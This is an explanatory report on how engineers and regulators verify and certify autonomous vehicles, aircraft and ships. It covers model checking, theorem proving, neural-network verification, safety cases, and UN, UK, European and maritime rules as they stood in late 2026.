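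In theorem proving, an engineer writes a proof that the system has the property, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. A proof can cover infinitely many states, such as every speed between 0 and 30 m/s. If the system changes, engineers can rerun the old proof and repair only the steps that no longer work. But a failed proof doesn't produce a counterexample, so they have to work out whether the system or the proof is wrong.

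Runtime verification checks the real machine while it runs. It takes a property and a stream of time-stamped sensor and software values, and reports whether the property holds at each moment. It covers only the current run, and it detects a violation too late if the violation is itself the accident. Runtime assurance therefore adds a safe controller that the system can switch to.

Testing means running a finished system in chosen situations and checking whether it behaves correctly in each. It can reveal faults but cannot show that there are none, although enough tests without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate.

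Fisher and colleagues matched these methods to their three layers in 2020:

| Method | Reactions | Rules | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Only with coarse models or special numerical methods | Widely used | Used on belief-desire-intention agents |
| Theorem proving | Used for aircraft and car control | Widely used | Rare |
| Runtime verification | Used | Widely used | Used to monitor norms and block unethical actions |
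| Testing | Common | Common | No known proposals |

Rules suit model checking because a program can represent them with a finite number of states, such as "clearance given" or "clearance not given". Reactions involve speeds and distances that vary continuously, so verifying them usually requires invariant sets. Model checking can also verify explicitly ranked principles, as in the proof that Ethan always chooses its least unethical plan.

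As the last cell of the table notes, Fisher and colleagues said they knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer. They come close to making one themselves when they suggest testing software in scenarios that pose ethical challenges. In the same year, Costello and Xu (2020) presented a preliminary approach to certifying a controller that chooses a landing site, a decision reserved in aviation for qualified pilots, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*.

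Researchers have since run many tests of this kind, including the ASIMOV benchmarks and the experiments with simulated rescue vehicles and office agents. Scoring these tests requires a correct answer, but people often disagree about what a machine should do in an emergency. Testers can also only write scenarios that they foresee. A scenario can still be new to the machine and its designers if the tester keeps it secret, but once it is public, developers can train their systems to pass it.

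### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked a program that makes decisions in place of a pilot. Under British guidelines at the time, an unmanned aircraft should be at least as safe as a manned one and behave equivalently, so the team tried to show that its program obeyed the same rules as human pilots.

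The aircraft existed only in a simulator. Its decision-maker, the Executive, was a belief-desire-intention agent that decided when to ask for clearance, taxi, take off, avoid another aircraft or divert. It divided each mission into 11 phases. A separate planner calculated the routes, and a flight control system operated the engine and control surfaces. The Executive queried its seven subsystems one at a time, partly to limit the number of states.

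For most of the checks, the model checker supplied the messages that the subsystems might send, such as a warning of an approaching aircraft, in place of a model of the physical world. It then followed every branch of the Executive's response. It ran the Executive's own code rather than a simplified description, so nobody had to show that the description matched the code.

The paper lists 23 properties. Seven came from the Rules of the Air, and most of the others came from interviews with experts about airmanship. One property, in the notation used earlier for traffic rules, is

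G(believes(intruder) → F believes(emergency avoidance)).

One formula requires that whenever the Executive believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it must eventually believe it has entered the emergency-avoidance phase. The team used this formula for three rules: to turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on, to take all possible measures to prevent a collision, and not to fly dangerously close to anyone.

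The formula does not mention a right turn. Webster and colleagues assumed the planner would choose a route to the right and the flight control system would follow it. F also sets no deadline, so an agent that entered the phase after the moment of collision would satisfy the formula.

The airmanship properties also lose some of their meaning when formalized. Experts said that a commander should check the fuel before taxiing. The formal version requires the Executive to have a belief about the fuel level whenever it orders a taxi route, but doesn't require the level to be high enough. Another property requires the Executive to eventually stop trying to complete a mission it has already completed, which a human pilot would do without being told.

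### What simulation added

One rule forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. A message that an aircraft is approaching contains no distances, so the team could check only part of this rule using messages. They therefore built a simple physical model with positions, speeds and headings, in which an intruder flew straight at the unmanned aircraft. The model checker varied the range of the detection sensor from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. The unmanned aircraft stayed more than 500 feet from the intruder every time.

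The team then ran the same encounter in a detailed flight simulator. With the longest sensor range, the smallest separation was 1,129 feet in the physical model but 820 feet in the simulator. They found this was mainly because the modelled aircraft changed heading instantly, while the simulated one turned gradually. When they gave the model the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the model's smallest separation fell to 929 feet. They repeated the check with the corrected model, and the rule still held.

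The original error was dangerous because the model overstated the separation. With an overstatement of 309 feet, a true separation of 291 feet would appear as 600 feet and pass. The corrected model still overstated the separation by 109 feet, which was harmless here only because the margin was larger. The comparison was also with another simulation, not a real aircraft.

Model checking also found a fault that simulation had missed. The Executive stored a belief about the aircraft's fuel level at three points in each mission but deleted it at only two, so it could end up with two fuel levels in memory, one out of date. It might then have approved a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel. Simulation missed the fault because the aircraft always started with plenty of fuel. The model checker found a violation in less than six minutes. After the team added the missing deletion, checking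 the property again took almost two hours and covered 365 states.

A more realistic model does not always give a stronger result. When the model checker supplies messages directly, it can try both cases, with and without an approaching intruder. In a physical model, an intruder may never approach from a particular direction, in which case the model checker never explores the Executive's response. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

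The verification depended on accurate sensors, a reliable planner, a flight control system that carried out every command, and a remote pilot who could take over at any time. The physical model contained only one intruder, which flew at the same constant height as the unmanned aircraft. The properties cover only some of the Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words and contain passages that can be read in several ways, according to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023).

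### A correct decision from a false belief

Suppose engineers prove that a car's decision-making agent has the property

G(believes(pedestrian ahead) → brakes).

The formula doesn't require the agent's beliefs to be correct. If the perception software classifies a pedestrian as a shadow, the agent has no belief about a pedestrian, and the car can hit her without violating the formula. A car with all its cameras covered would also satisfy the formula, because the agent would never believe that anyone was ahead.

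People outside the car care about a different property:

G(pedestrian ahead → brakes).

To get from the first to the second, engineers also need

G(pedestrian ahead → believes(pedestrian ahead)).

Whether the car's perception software detects pedestrians in time depends on cameras, light, clothing and streets, so nobody can prove that it will by examining the agent. If the software detects 99.9 percent of pedestrians in time, the car brakes in time for at most 99.9 percent of them, even with a complete proof about the agent's decisions.

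The proof is still useful because it rules out one cause of failure. Engineers investigating a collision can then concentrate on perception and braking.

### Why neural networks are hard to verify

Driving software usually uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. Engineers have a complete description of the network, which is a long list of numbers and simple operations, but two obstacles limit what they can prove about it.

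The more basic obstacle is that nobody can write down the property to be proved. A formula for "this image contains a pedestrian" would have to cover every posture, coat, wheelchair and half-hidden child, and such a formula could replace the network. Researchers usually prove a weaker property called local robustness: if the network detects a pedestrian in an image, it still detects her after any change that alters each pixel by no more than a small amount. Heavy rain or a different camera angle changes the pixels by far more, so the proof doesn't cover them. A robust network can also be inaccurate, because it can give the same wrong answer for every slightly altered version of an image.

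The other obstacle is the amount of calculation. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero if it is not. Take a network with two such units:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), output = a + b,

where x lies between −1 and 1. Engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A quick method calculates the range of each unit separately. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the output could be as high as 2, and the proof fails. A slower method splits the problem. If x is positive, b is zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, a is zero and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. The property holds, but proving it took two cases.

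Each further unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification tools combine the two methods, using ranges to rule out most cases at once and splitting only where necessary. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool named Reluplex to prove properties of networks of this size from an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every instance quickly.

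Newer tools can prove local robustness for some image networks with millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but the vision-language models that now reason about road scenes and robot tasks have billions. Larger computers and better algorithms may narrow that gap, but engineers would still lack a definition of a pedestrian to verify against. Requirements for the aircraft networks were easier to define because each network had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Engineers could state in physical terms that the network must never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing.

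### Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single method covers a whole car, so developers combine the results of several in a safety case. The safety case starts with a claim about the car, divides it into smaller claims, and gives an argument and evidence for each.

Suppose the top claim is that a fleet will brake in time for pedestrians in its path, and that the fleet meets a million of them a year. One supporting claim is that perception misses no more than one pedestrian in 100,000, based on recorded encounters. Another is that the agent always brakes for a pedestrian it has detected, based on model checking. A third is that the brakes fail no more than once in ten million uses, based on track and component tests. The expected failures each year are then about 10 from perception, none from the agent and 0.1 from the brakes.

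Written out like this, the safety case shows that more evidence would help the perception claim, while a second proof about the agent would add nothing. To support the perception claim with 95 percent confidence, the developer would need about 300,000 consecutive representative encounters without a miss, and would have to explain why they were representative. That explanation is usually the weakest part of the argument, because it depends on situations the fleet has not yet encountered.

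Results from formal tools also need an argument linking them to the safety claims they are meant to support. Denney and Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center developed a way to add a tool's output and the reasoning behind it to a safety case automatically, and applied it to the autopilot software of an unmanned aircraft. A reviewer can then judge whether a proof supports the full claim or only a narrower one about the software's estimate of its situation.

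Several standards describe what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists topics the case must address but doesn't set a required level of performance. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the choice of training data. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* covers design, verification and monitoring after release for vehicles at levels 3 and 4. It exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it was published.

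A developer can follow all of these standards and still produce a poor argument, because they mostly specify which questions to answer. It therefore matters a great deal who reviews the argument. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless independent experts assess them.

Fisher and colleagues raise the more basic problem that certification often assumes a machine has a limited number of hazards, that engineers can identify them all in advance, and that they won't change during the machine's life. The first two assumptions don't hold on public roads, and the third doesn't hold for a machine that keeps learning after release or whose maker replaces its software every few weeks. The safety case for such a machine therefore has to change as the machine does.

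### Requirements from human licences

Every method so far needs a stated property, and regulations leave many properties unstated because the people who wrote them expected a trained person to be in charge. Fisher and colleagues propose deriving these properties from how people obtain licences. If a machine takes over a licensed job, engineers can review the abilities a person must show to get the licence and decide how to assess the software for them.

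An autonomous system's knowledge, physical skills and ethical priorities need different tests. A written exam works for people because they cannot memorise everything and so have to reason about the subject, but software can store every answer without being able to apply any of them. An assessor should therefore test the software's knowledge in situations where it must use that knowledge to act properly, such as a flight affected by an official notice about a closed runway. The assessor can use simulations to test physical skills like landing. If the software has an explicit ranking of ethical priorities, engineers can verify it. Otherwise, they have to rely on test scenarios.

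A machine needs to pass only the tests relevant to its intended use. An autopilot that operates only at cruising altitude does not need to show that it can land, although every human pilot must.

It is harder to list the abilities that no examiner tests because every candidate has them. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and she may recognise that an unfamiliar sound is bad. Examiners do not ask whether she would crash on purpose, since she wants to live. She would also notice if a wing came off, so no regulation requires her to keep checking that both are attached. Software might detect only the resulting instability and keep choosing manoeuvres that need both wings.

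Fisher and colleagues mention a real case in which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. A program that dealt with each alert separately could have followed every procedure correctly without identifying the cause.

Examiners worry about pilots who are aggressive, impulsive or too proud to accept criticism, but software that replaces a pilot doesn't need to be tested for these traits. Other requirements come from the cockpit controls, which may be designed for an operator who has hands, cannot press two distant switches at once and needs a moment to understand a situation before taking over. Engineers can keep these controls, add a separate connection for the software or replace the controls altogether, but in each case they have to check which of those assumptions about the operator the aircraft's safety relied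 on.

The proposal gives engineers a systematic place to start, but it cannot guarantee a complete list of the abilities a machine needs. People notice an unstated ability mainly when it is missing, so the first evidence that a machine lacks one may be an accident. The licence also covers the job as humans do it. Human drivers do not share a queue for help, so the licence would not have led anyone to test whether hundreds of cars can ask for help at the same time.

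### What regulators ask for

Regulators can set fixed limits, require compliance with rules, or compare the machine with a person of good judgement. These are the main demands in four sectors and jurisdictions:

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Approved by a UN forum, not yet in force | Judgement of a competent and careful driver, plus traffic rules |
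| Safety principles under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act | Draft | Judgement of a careful and competent driver |
| European aviation guidance on machine learning | Guidance, with formal specifications proposed in 2025 | Evidence about development, alongside aviation's fixed limits on failure |
| International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships | Voluntary code first, with a mandatory one planned for 2032 | Broad goals, plus the collision regulations |

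The UN forum's vote in June 2026 produced two texts. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it. It is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. The other is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to use it.

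The binding text has not yet been adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft, Regulation No. 185, on July 30. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

An older UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, contained fixed limits, including a top speed, initially 60 km/h, and a table of minimum following distances. A Japanese official who helped lead work on the new texts said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley also notes that the draft sets no single performance figure. Authorities review both the manufacturer's safety management and its safety case for the particular vehicle.

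The standard still includes rules that the car must obey traffic law, react properly to priority vehicles and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic, a requirement that covers some of what went wrong in San Francisco's power cut. GlobalAutoRegs (2025) describes a Chinese method for testing compliance, which has 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria and combines simulation, closed tracks and real roads.

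The comparison with a competent and careful driver is harder to test. A proposed guidance text, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats it as a general concept and asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may compare the car with data on a reference group of drivers or assess its behaviour directly, and the guidance does not treat either method as better.

The two methods can give different answers, so a manufacturer free to choose between them could pick the one that suits its record. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, which is strong evidence of safety under the first method. But its cars have failed the second on freeways, where they passed signs closing a ramp and continued into a construction zone, which a careful driver would not do.

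Even the first method depends on which human drivers are included. The drivers in Waymo's comparison had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If drunk, distracted and speeding drivers accounted for half of these crashes but only a tenth of the miles, the remaining drivers would have about 2.1 per million miles. A car with a rate of 3 would then be safer than the average driver but less safe than this group. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is below both figures.

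Consumer Reports similarly argued in its comments to NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also asked that incident reports include the miles driven, since a crash count alone is a poor measure of safety. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly through recalls once they are on the road. The agency asked for comments on the draft template in January 2026, but in May the country still had no federal safety rule for automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech.

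Britain is moving towards the same kind of standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish safety principles that will help it decide which vehicles may drive themselves. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that the law already uses the careful and competent driver as its benchmark for people. Courts therefore have experience in applying it, but usually to one driver's conduct after the event, while the government will have to apply it to a whole fleet beforehand.

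The draft has ten principles, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the consultation on it closed on September 9, 2026. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* groups the principles under five themes: vehicle control, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. Obeying the rules is thus only one part of careful driving. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

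For large aircraft, aviation regulators conventionally expect a system failure that would destroy the aircraft to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers rely on analysis of the design to show this, because showing it by flying would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Neural networks are difficult to analyze this way, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks in its guidance for evidence of how the developer chose the data, trained the network and tested it within a defined domain. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not those that decide without human oversight. In November 2025 the agency proposed similar formal specifications.

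The International Maritime Organization is regulating autonomous ships through goals rather than detailed technical requirements, and keeps a human master responsible for each ship even if nobody is on board. Its timetable, agreed in 2025, called for a voluntary code in 2026 and a mandatory one in force from January 2032. Autonomous ships also have to follow the collision regulations. Under Rule 2 of those regulations, ships must take the precautions that good seamanship calls for, and may have to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. A ship whose software can only follow the other rules therefore does not fully comply.
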